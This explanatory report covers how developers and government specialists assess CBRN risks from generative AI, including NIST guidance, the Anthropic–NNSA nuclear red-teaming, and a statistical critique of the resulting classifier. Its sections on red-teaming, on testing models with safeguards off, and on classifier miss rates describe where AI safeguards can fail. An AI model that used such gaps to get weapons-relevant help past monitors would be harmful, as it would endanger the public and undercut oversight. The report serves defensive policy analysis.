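# Involving national security specialists in managing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from generative AI

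## CBRN risks from generative AI and the specialists who understand them

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons harm people through poison, disease, radiation or a nuclear explosion. Generative AI systems produce text, code or images on request, and the large ones can readily explain laboratory science. Developers and governments have spent the past few years trying to determine whether this ability could help someone build a CBRN weapon. Many of the specialists best able to judge this are current or former government staff, and some of what they know is secret. AI companies therefore need a way to involve these specialists, and governments need a way to make them available without disclosing secrets.

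### How a model could help

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the risk as "CBRN Information or Capabilities". The term covers making it easier to access or put together seriously harmful information or design capabilities related to CBRN weapons.

Generative AI adds the least risk when it finds facts, since search engines already do that. It may add more when it explains them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, notes that current systems can troubleshoot a failing procedure and supply some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally pick up only at the laboratory bench. In one test that the review cites, OpenAI's o3, now an old model, did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

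A model can also combine pieces of information that may be harmless on their own. A burglar, for example, could use a holiday post, a street photograph and a club newsletter to work out which house is empty in August. A model can make such connections across a great many documents. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, raises this concern about civilian nuclear sites. Their operators have long been open with the public about safety and operations, which carried less risk when somebody had to request and read each document.

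Experts disagree about how much generative AI raises the real danger. In 2024 NIST cited studies in which language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine, but those models are now long out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a later trial, on harmless stand-in tasks, in which a model without safeguards helped substantially. It also records that several developers released models in 2025 with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said in *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 Financial Times report in The Irish Times, that scientists had not yet reached a consensus on the level of risk in biology. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, notes that developers and the British and American government testing institutes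 now treat a major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, but this does not establish how likely one is.

### Uplift, dual use and the tools of testing

Uplift is the ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what other available tools give them. Suppose forty people who have never baked try to make croissants. Half use only a search engine, and the other half also use a chatbot. If both groups' croissants are equally good, the chatbot provided no uplift, even if its recipe was excellent.

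The distinction matters because a model can give excellent instruction and still add little. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, run for Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. Reviewers rated the model's chemical instruction at expert level or above in 69% of cases. Yet the participants' chemical plans showed no "material" uplift, defined as a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring range. Participants with only the public internet did about as well.

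Researchers cannot run the croissant test with a real weapon. Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told the Financial Times that this rules out end-to-end testing in biology. Researchers instead use harmless proxy tasks, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria, or ask experts to grade plans on paper. Both methods need someone with knowledge of real weapons to judge how well the substitute matches the real thing.

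Knowledge is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, as much of microbiology does. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on its models, told the Financial Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. The term now applies to models as well. Under draft US guidance from NIST, a broadly trained model is dual use if, for instance, it could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire CBRN weapons.

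Removing every dangerous subject from a model would also remove much of what doctors and engineers want from it, so developers rely on safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring. Many filters are classifiers, which automatically sort text into harmless and concerning. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compares the nuclear classifier it built with US government experts to an email spam filter. Like a spam filter, a classifier can block harmless text, such as a student's nuclear engineering coursework, if it is too strict, or let a concerning conversation through if it is too lax.

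Developers use red-teaming to find where safeguards fail. Testers pose as people who want to misuse the system. This is good at showing that a failure is possible, but, as Gupta and colleagues point out, it does not by itself show that people in general would gain anything beyond what a search engine gives them.

### Why the four domains differ

Chemical weapons use toxic chemicals that harm the body directly. Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins from them, to cause disease or death. NIST notes that the relevant knowledge in both fields is often public, since medicine and industry depend on it and universities teach it. Physically producing the weapons is harder because it takes trained people, materials and infrastructure. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures remain serious obstacles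 for novices. These obstacles can be overcome, and people who work on these risks point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

Less information is secret about chemical and biological weapons than about nuclear weapons. What remains secret is parts of the record of old state programmes, some defensive research, and intelligence about who is trying to develop these weapons now. A university department can assess much of what a model outputs about a pathogen, but it is poorly placed to judge whether the output would have solved a problem that held a weapons programme back.

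A radiological weapon causes harm through ionising radiation or contamination, without a nuclear explosion. Much of the basic science is ordinary health physics, the discipline that protects hospital and reactor staff from radiation. The practical obstacle is obtaining radioactive material, which states license and guard.

Nuclear weapons release energy by fission or fusion, and the law itself restricts knowledge about them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets separate rules for a category of information called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, the category covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (broadly, plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed. It does not list devices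 that only spread radioactivity, so it covers radiological expertise less directly, although details of how a particular site protects its material may still be secret.

The definition of Restricted Data depends on the subject of the information, regardless of who or what wrote it. Under the current regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, new information must fall within that definition before it can count as Restricted Data. Text that a model composes from public physics might fall within it. This puts a company without access to the classified information in an uncomfortable position, because it cannot compare the text with that information.

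Nuclear security experts convened by the Frontier Model Forum in 2025 held that the main obstacle to a terrorist building a bomb is getting high-quality nuclear material, rather than knowledge, and that it may make more sense to test the defences of nuclear facilities than to concentrate on AI capabilities. They also found it hard to name nuclear knowledge that is harmful in isolation, apart from the threat to a particular site. Their argument concerns theft and sabotage, however, and doesn't cover a state that already has material but lacks design knowledge. The Forum left weapons development aside because progress there would have required extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information.

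Developers have also treated the domains differently. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025, it classed nuclear and radiological risks as research categories, meaning areas that could cause severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the models of that name, describes a red-teaming exercise that did not measure uplift. Outside researchers judged the answers on radiological and nuclear matters accurate but not technically detailed enough to act on.

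Gupta and colleagues measured uplift in all four domains and confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Biology showed the least. Amazon then changed the model's training and content moderation, and in a retest the model no longer crossed the thresholds. These results come from one model and from written plans that nobody carried out, which is too little evidence to conclude that radiological weapons are the main AI danger. They are still a reason not to assume that a given model helps most in the most discussed domain.

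### Who the specialists are

A national security specialist has expertise in weapons, threats or intelligence gained by working in or for government, often with a security clearance. In the United States, the best-known group works at the Department of Energy's national laboratories and at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for the nuclear stockpile and non-proliferation. Defence agencies employ scientists who work out how to protect troops from chemical and biological agents. Health agencies employ people who handle dangerous pathogens and plan for outbreaks. Intelligence analysts follow the groups and states that might want CBRN weapons. Contractors with clearances do some of each kind of work at private firms.

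No single office has all the knowledge needed to understand CBRN risks from generative AI. The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 report on AI and CBRN threats drew on the department's own experts, the Department of Energy, AI laboratories, academics and outside model evaluators, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024). Mary Ellen Callahan, who discussed the report with GZERO Media as head of the office that countered weapons of mass destruction, expected AI to lower barriers to entry for all actors, including malign ones.

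An academic biologist can say whether a protocol would work, but a weapons specialist may also know how earlier attempts failed, what real attackers tend to get wrong, and when the police usually intervene. To cover both kinds of knowledge, Gupta and colleagues recruited two panels for their trial. The technical experts had, for example, an advanced or completed doctorate in the field, specific weapons expertise, or decades of work in nuclear reactors. The operational experts had studied the tactics of terrorists and organised criminals, or had significant experience, typically ten years or more, in military, intelligence or law enforcement roles. The panels scored different things, and the model's effect on the science often differed from its effect on the practical side of an operation, which a panel of biologists alone would have missed.

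None of those criteria required a security clearance, though, and specialist evaluators outside government, such as SecureBio, already test models for the large developers. Companies can hire some of the expertise, but the part that governments have classified is harder to hire.

### Clearances and the divided knowledge

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set out a uniform system for classifying, safeguarding and declassifying US national security information. A security clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and show a need to know, meaning that a particular task requires a particular piece of information. For example, a cleared virologist at a defence laboratory is not entitled to see warhead drawings.

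AI companies can employ people with security clearances, and at least one has. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI researchers with clearances would review uses of its models in nuclear security work and consult on AI safety. But an employee who learns in a classified briefing which topics are dangerous is not allowed to share that with the uncleared colleagues who train the model or write its filters.

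The central difficulty is that developers and government weapons scientists each lack knowledge the other has. A developer knows what went into its model, how the model answers with the safeguards off, and what users ask it, but the law does not allow it to know which answers would be most dangerous to reveal. The weapons scientists know the danger, but they can see inside the model only if the developer shows them.

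OpenAI wrote in the 2024 system card, or safety report, for its o1 model that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data in its nuclear and radiological tests, which limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. It added that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the Department of Energy. It still concluded that o1 could not meaningfully assist in developing nuclear or radiological weapons. That conclusion covers only the steps OpenAI could test, and a government would presumably worry most about the others.

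Giving developers government secrets would defeat the purpose of secrecy, and even a test can leak. The questions that a model must never answer well show what a government thinks matters, and the answer key is even more sensitive. One response is classified evaluation, in which testers use secret information or secure facilities and only cleared people see the questions or the results. Developers are also limited in what they can share with governments, because they have users' conversations to protect. Independent researchers face legal risks too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that someone who runs or publishes a study of AI help with weapons may inadvertently breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

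The Frontier Model Forum hopes that specialists can tell developers about credible threats without revealing the sensitive details. Whether specialists can do this depends on the terms of each arrangement: what triggers their involvement, what access they get, who decides, and who can check the result.

Specialists might be called in because of a release date, a suspicious conversation, a legal duty, or a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that the developer sets in advance and that requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. If the developer alone judges whether one of these triggers has occurred, the specialists may be called in late or not at all. They may test the model through an ordinary public account or test a version with its safeguards removed, and finding no danger is much weaker evidence of safety in the first case. Some specialists may have the power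 to hold back a release, while others may only give advice that the company is free to ignore.

The main drawback of secrecy is that it makes evaluations harder to check. In its passage on radiological and nuclear assessment, *Gemini 2.5* identifies the assessors only as "an external group", so a reader of that passage cannot tell whether they had ever worked on weapons. If an evaluation is classified, the reader may not learn the result either, and has to rely on some other cleared body, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee, being both entitled and willing to examine it.

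## The NIST recommendation to involve national security professionals

According to NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), published in July 2024, organisations whose systems "may raise national security risks" should "involve national security professionals in mapping, measuring, and managing those risks". The recommendation, labelled GV-2.1-004, is one of just over 200 suggested actions, all voluntary. The profile adapts NIST's more general AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, to generative AI.

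### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The framework has four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and oversight. Map means working out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Measure means testing for those risks and estimating their size. Manage means acting on the results, which can include switching the system off.

A town opening a swimming pool does the same things. It maps the risk when it notices that small children will play near the deep end, measures it by timing how fast a lifeguard can get there, and manages it by putting up a rope. Governing includes deciding before opening day who can close the pool.

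NIST placed GV-2.1-004 under Govern 2.1, which concerns roles, responsibilities and lines of communication. This placement is sensible because an organisation needs to decide who contacts the specialists, and who receives their answer, before a test produces an alarming result. The action also calls for specialists to help map, measure and manage risks. A company that hires a weapons scientist only for a week of red-teaming before release has involved that person only in measuring. The scientist could also have helped with mapping, by advising beforehand which questions were worth testing, and with managing, by judging afterwards whether a proposed filter covered the dangerous part of a subject.

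NIST lists twelve risks of generative AI and tags each action with the risks it addresses. GV-2.1-004 has three tags: "CBRN Information or Capabilities"; "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", which includes material that incites or radicalises people; and "Information Security", which covers AI help with hacking and attacks on AI systems.

These risks call for different specialists, because a weapons scientist, a counter-terrorism analyst and a cyber specialist would each see part of the problem. One risk can also lead to another. A thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's account checks or monitoring, so poor information security can create a CBRN risk.

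### The actions that give it substance

GV-2.1-004 is too short to guide anyone by itself, but several other actions in the profile would give the specialists something to do.

Under GV-1.3-003, an organisation establishes a test plan and a response policy before developing highly capable models, then tests periodically for CBRN and offensive cyber risks. The timing matters because a company that writes its plan after seeing the results can choose tests that its model passes. Starting early also leaves time to find specialists and arrange their access. The wording is slightly odd because it refers to whether "the model may misuse" CBRN information, when the main worry is people misusing the model.

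GV-1.3-002 concerns the minimum thresholds that an organisation reviews when it makes its "go" or "no-go" decision on release. NIST does not give numbers for these thresholds, and setting them for CBRN risks takes specialist judgement, because someone has to decide what score on a harmless proxy task would be alarming. Under a separate action, MS-2.3-003, the organisation shares its test results with the people who can approve a release. Otherwise, a specialist's warning might not reach them.

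In GV-1.3-007, NIST suggests a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. It also suggests setting criteria for deactivation and a procedure for escalating incidents to whoever is responsible for risk. Such a plan works best while the company controls every copy of the model. If the company has published the weights, it can stop its own service but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

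GV-3.2-001 recommends independent evaluation, with its type and rigour in proportion to the risk, but is less clear about how independent the evaluators must be. Another action, MS-1.3-003, has an organisation verify that its testers did not directly help develop the same model, but an employee from a different department could meet that condition. This check helps prevent people from evaluating their own work, but it doesn't let anyone outside the organisation see the result.

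NIST acknowledges in an appendix that specialists can be hard to recruit for red-teaming. It suggests that members of the public could write test questions for experts to modify or verify. This makes good use of scarce expertise in many fields, but it is less suitable for questions about weapons. Members of the public would start from public knowledge, and an expert with a security clearance could reveal secrets by correcting their questions.

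GV-2.1-005 recommends protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe that their organisation is breaking the law, has already harmed public safety, or poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to it. The last standard is hard to meet for CBRN risks, because an engineer who suspects that the tests missed something may not be allowed to see the evidence, and a cleared specialist who has the evidence may not be allowed to show it to the engineer. The action does not name an office that could receive a report from either of them.

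### What NIST left open

NIST gives no test for when a system "may raise" national security risks. The phrase could be read broadly enough to cover almost any capable general-purpose model, or so narrowly that it might have covered none in 2024, when NIST still thought language models added little to what a search engine provides. Later evidence has made that view outdated.

The profile supports both readings. NIST wrote that it had left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, but its passage on CBRN opens with what generative AI may enable "in the future". A company could cite the first statement to justify not consulting national security specialists, while a cautious company could cite the second as a reason to consult them.

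The profile also does not list people or offices to call. A retired weapons inspector, a consultant with a security clearance, a national laboratory and the FBI could all count as national security professionals, but they would bring very different knowledge. NIST does not explain how a company's staff could obtain clearances, or how a cleared specialist could pass a warning to people without clearances.

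The most serious gap in the recommendation is that it does not say how much authority the specialists should have. "Involve" could mean anything from a phone call to a veto over a model's release. A company could consult a specialist, ignore the advice, release the model and still have followed the recommendation.

Some of this vagueness is defensible. NIST wrote the profile for organisations of every kind and says that not every action is relevant to all of them. A list of government contacts would also have become outdated; the US testing centre, for example, has since changed its name. These reasons do less to explain why the profile omits decision rights, since even a very general document could have recommended that organisations record in advance whether their specialists advise or decide.

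### What Johns Hopkins asked NIST to change

NIST published a draft of the profile in April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research group that studies pandemics and biological weapons, commented that the draft's risk category, "CBRN Information", was both too broad and too narrow.

The Center considered the term too broad because it could cover general facts about anthrax, a naturally occurring disease that doctors need to understand. It also considered the term too narrow, since a model can contribute to a catastrophe without providing information. Its examples were a model that tutors a novice through the practical difficulties of laboratory work, and automated laboratory equipment that does the work itself. The Center proposed "CBRN Capabilities" instead, defined to cover only harm on the scale of a whole society.

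The Center also wanted NIST to treat the four domains separately, since measures that reduce one risk may do little for another. For instance, specialised AI tools for biological design were advancing quickly, and faster than nuclear and radiological design tools. The Center said that its own staff were experts in biological risks and would not comment on the threat in the other three domains, so a company that consulted only them would still need other experts on, for example, nuclear risks.

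The Center also complained that the draft's CBRN actions concentrated on removing dangerous information from training data. It asked for measures during training, at deployment and afterwards as well. Because organisations have limited resources, it recommended that they start with the most severe biological risks, those that could cause a pandemic, rather than try to assess every dual-use question in biology.

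The Center was also less reassured than NIST by the early studies. In an OpenAI experiment, experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on all five measures of bioweapons planning, although the differences were not statistically significant. The small studies published by then had not properly tested models trained specially on relevant scientific literature, or language models used with biological design tools. The Center's criticism was fair, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

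NIST's final text partly adopted the Center's proposals. NIST renamed the category "CBRN Information or Capabilities", and the profile includes monitoring for CBRN risks after deployment. However, NIST kept the four domains under one heading, so an organisation that follows the tags learns that it has a CBRN problem but not which kind of specialist it needs.

### More detail in the draft guidance on misuse

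NIST released a more specialised document on 26 July 2024, the same day as the final profile. According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, it was draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the government testing centre then housed at NIST. The institute released a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), for another round of comments in January 2025.

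The profile is for any organisation and covers topics from copyright to weapons. The misuse draft covers only the deliberate use of powerful general-purpose models to cause harm, and it is mainly for the companies that first develop them. This narrower scope allowed the Institute to be much more specific about specialists. The Institute acknowledged that developers may lack both the expertise to assess chemical and biological risks and access to people who have it.

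In an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the Institute wrote that assessing these risks "requires close coordination" between developers and US government entities. The government can contribute what it knows about the people who might misuse a model, and about the technical and practical factors that decide whether they succeed. Together they can then estimate three things for each scenario:

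- how severe the harm would be
- how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do
- how likely the model is to help the attacker past a particular obstacle

A developer working alone might treat a fluent answer about a laboratory procedure as a grave danger, while a government specialist might know that would-be attackers usually fail at a different step that the model doesn't help with. The developer might also overlook a dull-looking answer that removes the obstacle that would have stopped an attacker.

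The Institute suggests involving experts well before release. Developers could let them experiment with unfinished versions of a model during training to look for unanticipated kinds of misuse. The Institute considers groups of experts most valuable when they combine scientific knowledge with security experience, and suggests that developers record where the experts disagree. For red-teaming, it recommends testers who are independent of the developer and know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. It also suggests that developers consider testing the model both with and without its safeguards.

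The draft also partly addresses the problem of checking secret work. The Institute suggests that developers could publish how they recruited and organised their expert panels, but share detailed threat scenarios and estimates of specific risks only with a smaller group. Readers would then know what sort of people had assessed a model, even if they could not see the findings. Google's description of its Gemini 2.5 assessors as "an external group" would not provide this level of detail.

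The Institute's recommendations came closer than the profile to what Johns Hopkins had requested. They cover the period from before training until after release, and include an appendix on chemical and biological risks. Another appendix covers cyber risks, but none covers nuclear or radiological risks, although nuclear weapons are the subject on which private developers most need the government's help. The passage on coordination doesn't name a government office to contact either, and it leaves the final decision on release to the developer.

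### Legal standing

Neither document creates a legal duty. NIST wrote the profile because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to produce it. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The misuse draft cites the same order, along with a statute on AI research and a presidential memorandum on national security.

Revoking the order that called for the profile did not withdraw the profile, which NIST's publication record still listed in April 2026. NIST is revising the parent framework, so the numbering and content of actions such as GV-2.1-004 may change. NIST is not a regulator and does not inspect AI companies. An organisation can ignore GV-2.1-004 without penalty unless it has committed to following the profile, for example in a contract with a customer.

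### Two companies that follow the recommendation

A developer about to train one of the world's most capable models can hardly deny that the model may raise national security risks, so it needs specialists before training starts. They would help it describe who might misuse the model, for what purpose, and at which steps the model could help. They would also help choose the tests and decide which results would block a release. The developer would write down who makes the release decision and whether the specialists can overrule anyone.

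During training, the specialists would test unfinished versions of the model. Before release, they would test it with and without safeguards and report their findings directly to the executives who approve the launch. After release, they would remain on call, because an expert may need to review a suspicious conversation within hours. The developer would still need a separate arrangement with the government, such as a testing agreement, to gain access to classified knowledge.

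A firm of 150 people that sells a chemistry assistant to paint and glue manufacturers might rent a language model from a large developer, fine-tune it (train it further) on the firm's own laboratory records, and connect it to a library of technical papers. The developer would have tested the model without these changes, so the firm could not assume that the developer had already dealt with weapons risks. NIST recommends that organisations reassess a model after fine-tuning it or connecting it to new sources, and check that the fine-tuning has not weakened its safeguards.

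The firm could begin by reading the developer's safety report and asking which chemical tests the specialists ran. It could then hire a former chemical defence scientist for a few days, first to review the product plan and later to judge a sample of answers. It does not need a standing team of weapons scientists, and even these steps would probably be excessive if the assistant only chose paints from a fixed catalogue.

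The Institute's misuse draft describes comparing a new model with an existing one whose risks are better understood, a method that would suit a firm with little money. The firm would give the assistant and the original model the same harmless chemistry problems. If they performed about equally well, the developer's earlier assessment would be more relevant to the assistant. If the assistant did much better, the firm would have a reason to pay for a longer review. However, the comparison depends on the quality of the original assessment, which the firm may have to take on trust if the developer keeps its results confidential.

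The firm also has less control over the model than the developer does. It can withdraw its own product or limit sales to businesses whose identity it has checked, but it cannot change the model for anyone else. If its consultant gets a worrying answer from the model, the firm should tell the developer, which can fix the model for all its customers and is more likely to know whom to call in government.

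## Nuclear risk: Anthropic and the US nuclear weapons agency

In April 2024, three months before NIST published its recommendation, specialists from the NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks. Anthropic had sought a partner because it found these risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone. By August 2025, the work had led to a classifier, which Anthropic built using a list of warning signs from the NNSA. Anthropic describes the cooperation as voluntary, so other developers have no obligation to do the same.

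### Red-teaming in a Top Secret environment

Anthropic disclosed the tests in November 2024, in the Axios article *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA staff had been checking since April whether people could abuse Claude 3 Sonnet for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to work with NNSA and the national laboratories to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment.

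Even the test questions can be secret, so a weapons scientist cannot type them into an ordinary chatbot, which would send them to the company's servers. In a classified environment, the scientist can ask the questions and compare the answers with classified knowledge without the company seeing any of it.

The drawback is that Anthropic learns little about the results. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, NNSA protects sensitive nuclear information by giving the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic does not publish the results or run its own nuclear or radiological evaluations. It therefore depends on NNSA to tell it whether its models are dangerous in these two domains, and the public has to trust Anthropic to act on that information.

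NNSA had no evident power over releases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, and the pilot was still running five months later, so completing it cannot have been a condition of that model's release. After consulting external experts, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, decided which safeguards Claude Opus 4.6 needed. NNSA could presumably have warned Anthropic of a danger, and the company would have had strong reasons to listen, but the procedure in the system card gives the agency no veto.

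Anthropic's accounts also leave out whether NNSA tested models with their safeguards removed. Without such tests, a refusal would have shown little about what information the model contained.

### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

The law is another reason for a company not to do this testing alone. Most classified information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton University legal analysis by Zhang and Henderson, explains that Restricted Data, under the Atomic Energy Act, is instead secret from the moment somebody creates it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

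This has affected people with no access to secrets. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

Three years later, the writer Howard Morland prepared an article on the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*. He had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and pieced the explanation together from what he collected. The government sued to stop publication. It accepted that the science was publicly available, but argued that Morland had combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction.

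A language model also combines public sources, and can do so far faster than Morland could. Zhang and Henderson conclude there is a "high chance" that the Act would make a model liable for communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the information from public material. In practice, the developer would presumably be liable.

That conclusion may be too strong. The criminal provisions apply to someone who intends to injure the United States, or has reason to believe that the information will be used to injure it. The ruling against *The Progressive* does not bind other courts. The magazine also knew what it was about to print, whereas a developer does not read each answer before the user sees it.

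Zhang and Henderson offer a partial response, which is that the judge seemed to infer the magazine's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information itself, and a future court could do the same with a developer. The court could also cite the developer's own warnings. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that it believed the world was substantially closer to real CBRN risks from advanced models. On this reading, a developer that is open about the danger supplies evidence that it knew of it, which creates a bad incentive to stay quiet.

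An engineer who tests an unreleased model by asking for help with a weapon design may get a plausible answer and have no reliable way to tell whether it is right. A wrong answer may be harmless, but a right one may put Restricted Data on an ordinary laptop, and the engineer cannot safely email it to a colleague for a second opinion. Having cleared people run the test in a classified environment avoids most of this problem.

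The legal position is worse for a developer that publishes its model's weights. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if anyone could retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, the weights might be born secret. A company that keeps its weights private can filter what the model produces, so perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

The Act also gives the government considerable power over a developer that does not cooperate. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to evaluate a model's outputs, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction against anyone "about to" violate the Act. Because the Act is federal law, it may also override state rules on the same information. Zhang and Henderson mention SB 1047, a 2024 California AI bill that the Act might have partly overridden.

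They want the government to tell developers when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy and how to have it evaluated. Private conversations with officials may be enough for a handful of large companies, but Anthropic's partnership with NNSA doesn't help smaller developers, who will eventually build models that are just as capable.

### Building a classifier without passing on secrets

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA staff had a good idea of what a worrying conversation with Claude looked like, but they still had to explain this to people without clearances.

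Their answer was a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish possible weapons development from harmless discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says in its technical account of the project that NNSA developed the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company. Anthropic could then learn what to watch for without being told the sensitive details behind the list.

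Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that could identify concerning queries in real time. They then needed examples to test it on, but real conversations were hard to use because Anthropic had to protect its users' data and NNSA had to keep some of its information classified.

They used synthetic prompts instead, invented for the purpose. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate test cases, some concerning and some harmless. A company spokesperson said there were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

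Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier in response to their comments, and the two organisations repeated the cycle.

The specialists contributed most to the checking. Anthropic could have listed alarming words without help, but it needed the specialists to judge whether a dull question about, say, a piece of industrial equipment was one that a weapons programme would need to ask. In NIST's terms, NNSA helped to map and manage the risk as well as measure it.

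When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it said the system was already running on Claude traffic. The technical account describes something more limited, an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of that traffic. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company*, reported that Anthropic was also developing a way to block concerning conversations. Monitoring can help the company catch a user who keeps coming back, but unlike blocking, it may not stop the first answer from reaching that user.

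There is much less evidence on radiological risk. Wendin Smith, then the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios in 2024 that it was important to test for outputs that could represent "nuclear or radiological risks". Anthropic says NNSA evaluates its models for both. Salem wrote that the planned blocking would cover information that could help someone build a dirty bomb, which uses conventional explosives to spread radioactive material.

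However, Anthropic published a detection rate only for nuclear weapons queries. Someone planning a dirty bomb would ask about different things from someone designing a warhead, so a classifier that is good at spotting one could be poor at spotting the other. This is unfortunate, because the Amazon trial by Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological domain.

### What 96% accuracy means

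Press reports, such as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), put the classifier's accuracy at 96%. According to Anthropic's technical account, the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries among the synthetic prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These numbers imply that about 73% of the test prompts were weapons queries. There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed weapons query. The classifier missed 5.2% of the weapons queries, and these misses made up 3.8% of all the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2 = 0.73). If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were weapons queries, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 were harmless.

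Real conversations have a very different mix, so overall accuracy is a poor measure. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand is concerning, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

Suppose that Claude's users have 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects, and that 100 of these are concerning. (These are invented figures; Anthropic says only that nuclear conversations are rare.) At the detection rate from the test, the classifier flags about 95 of the 100 and misses about five. The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags the other 99,900 conversations:

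| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Concerning conversations flagged | Share of flags that are concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 95 | 100% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 3.7% | about 3,700 | 95 | 2.5% |

Anthropic's test was too small to show which row of the table is closest to the truth. If the real false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance that none of 80 harmless prompts triggers a false alarm is (1 − *f*)^80. At a rate of 1%, that chance is about 45%. It falls to 5% at a rate of about 3.7%, which is why the table stops there. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

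The problem gets worse as concerning conversations become rarer. If only ten of the 100,000 were concerning, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the reviewers would face over 100 harmless conversations for each concerning one.

The detection rate is more certain because the test included more weapons queries. Even so, 11 misses out of 220 are compatible with a true miss rate between about 3% and 9%. The misses also may not be random. If the classifier overlooks one type of question, someone who asks that type could go unnoticed every time.

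All of this assumes that the synthetic prompts resemble what users write, but Anthropic found that actual traffic was "more complex and surprising" than its test data. During events in the Middle East that drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic also doesn't state whether the published figures come from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to refine the classifier, which would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

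Anthropic's original claim was therefore too strong. It wrote that the lack of false positives suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but about 80 prompts are too few to establish that.

Anthropic reduces the effect of false alarms with a second stage of review, called hierarchical summarisation, in which a system looks at several flagged conversations together. With the extra context, the system correctly classified the news discussions as harmless. A second stage like this makes a fairly high false-alarm rate in the first stage tolerable, provided it doesn't also dismiss real cases. Anthropic has not given an error rate for the two stages combined, the figure that would matter most to users and to NNSA.

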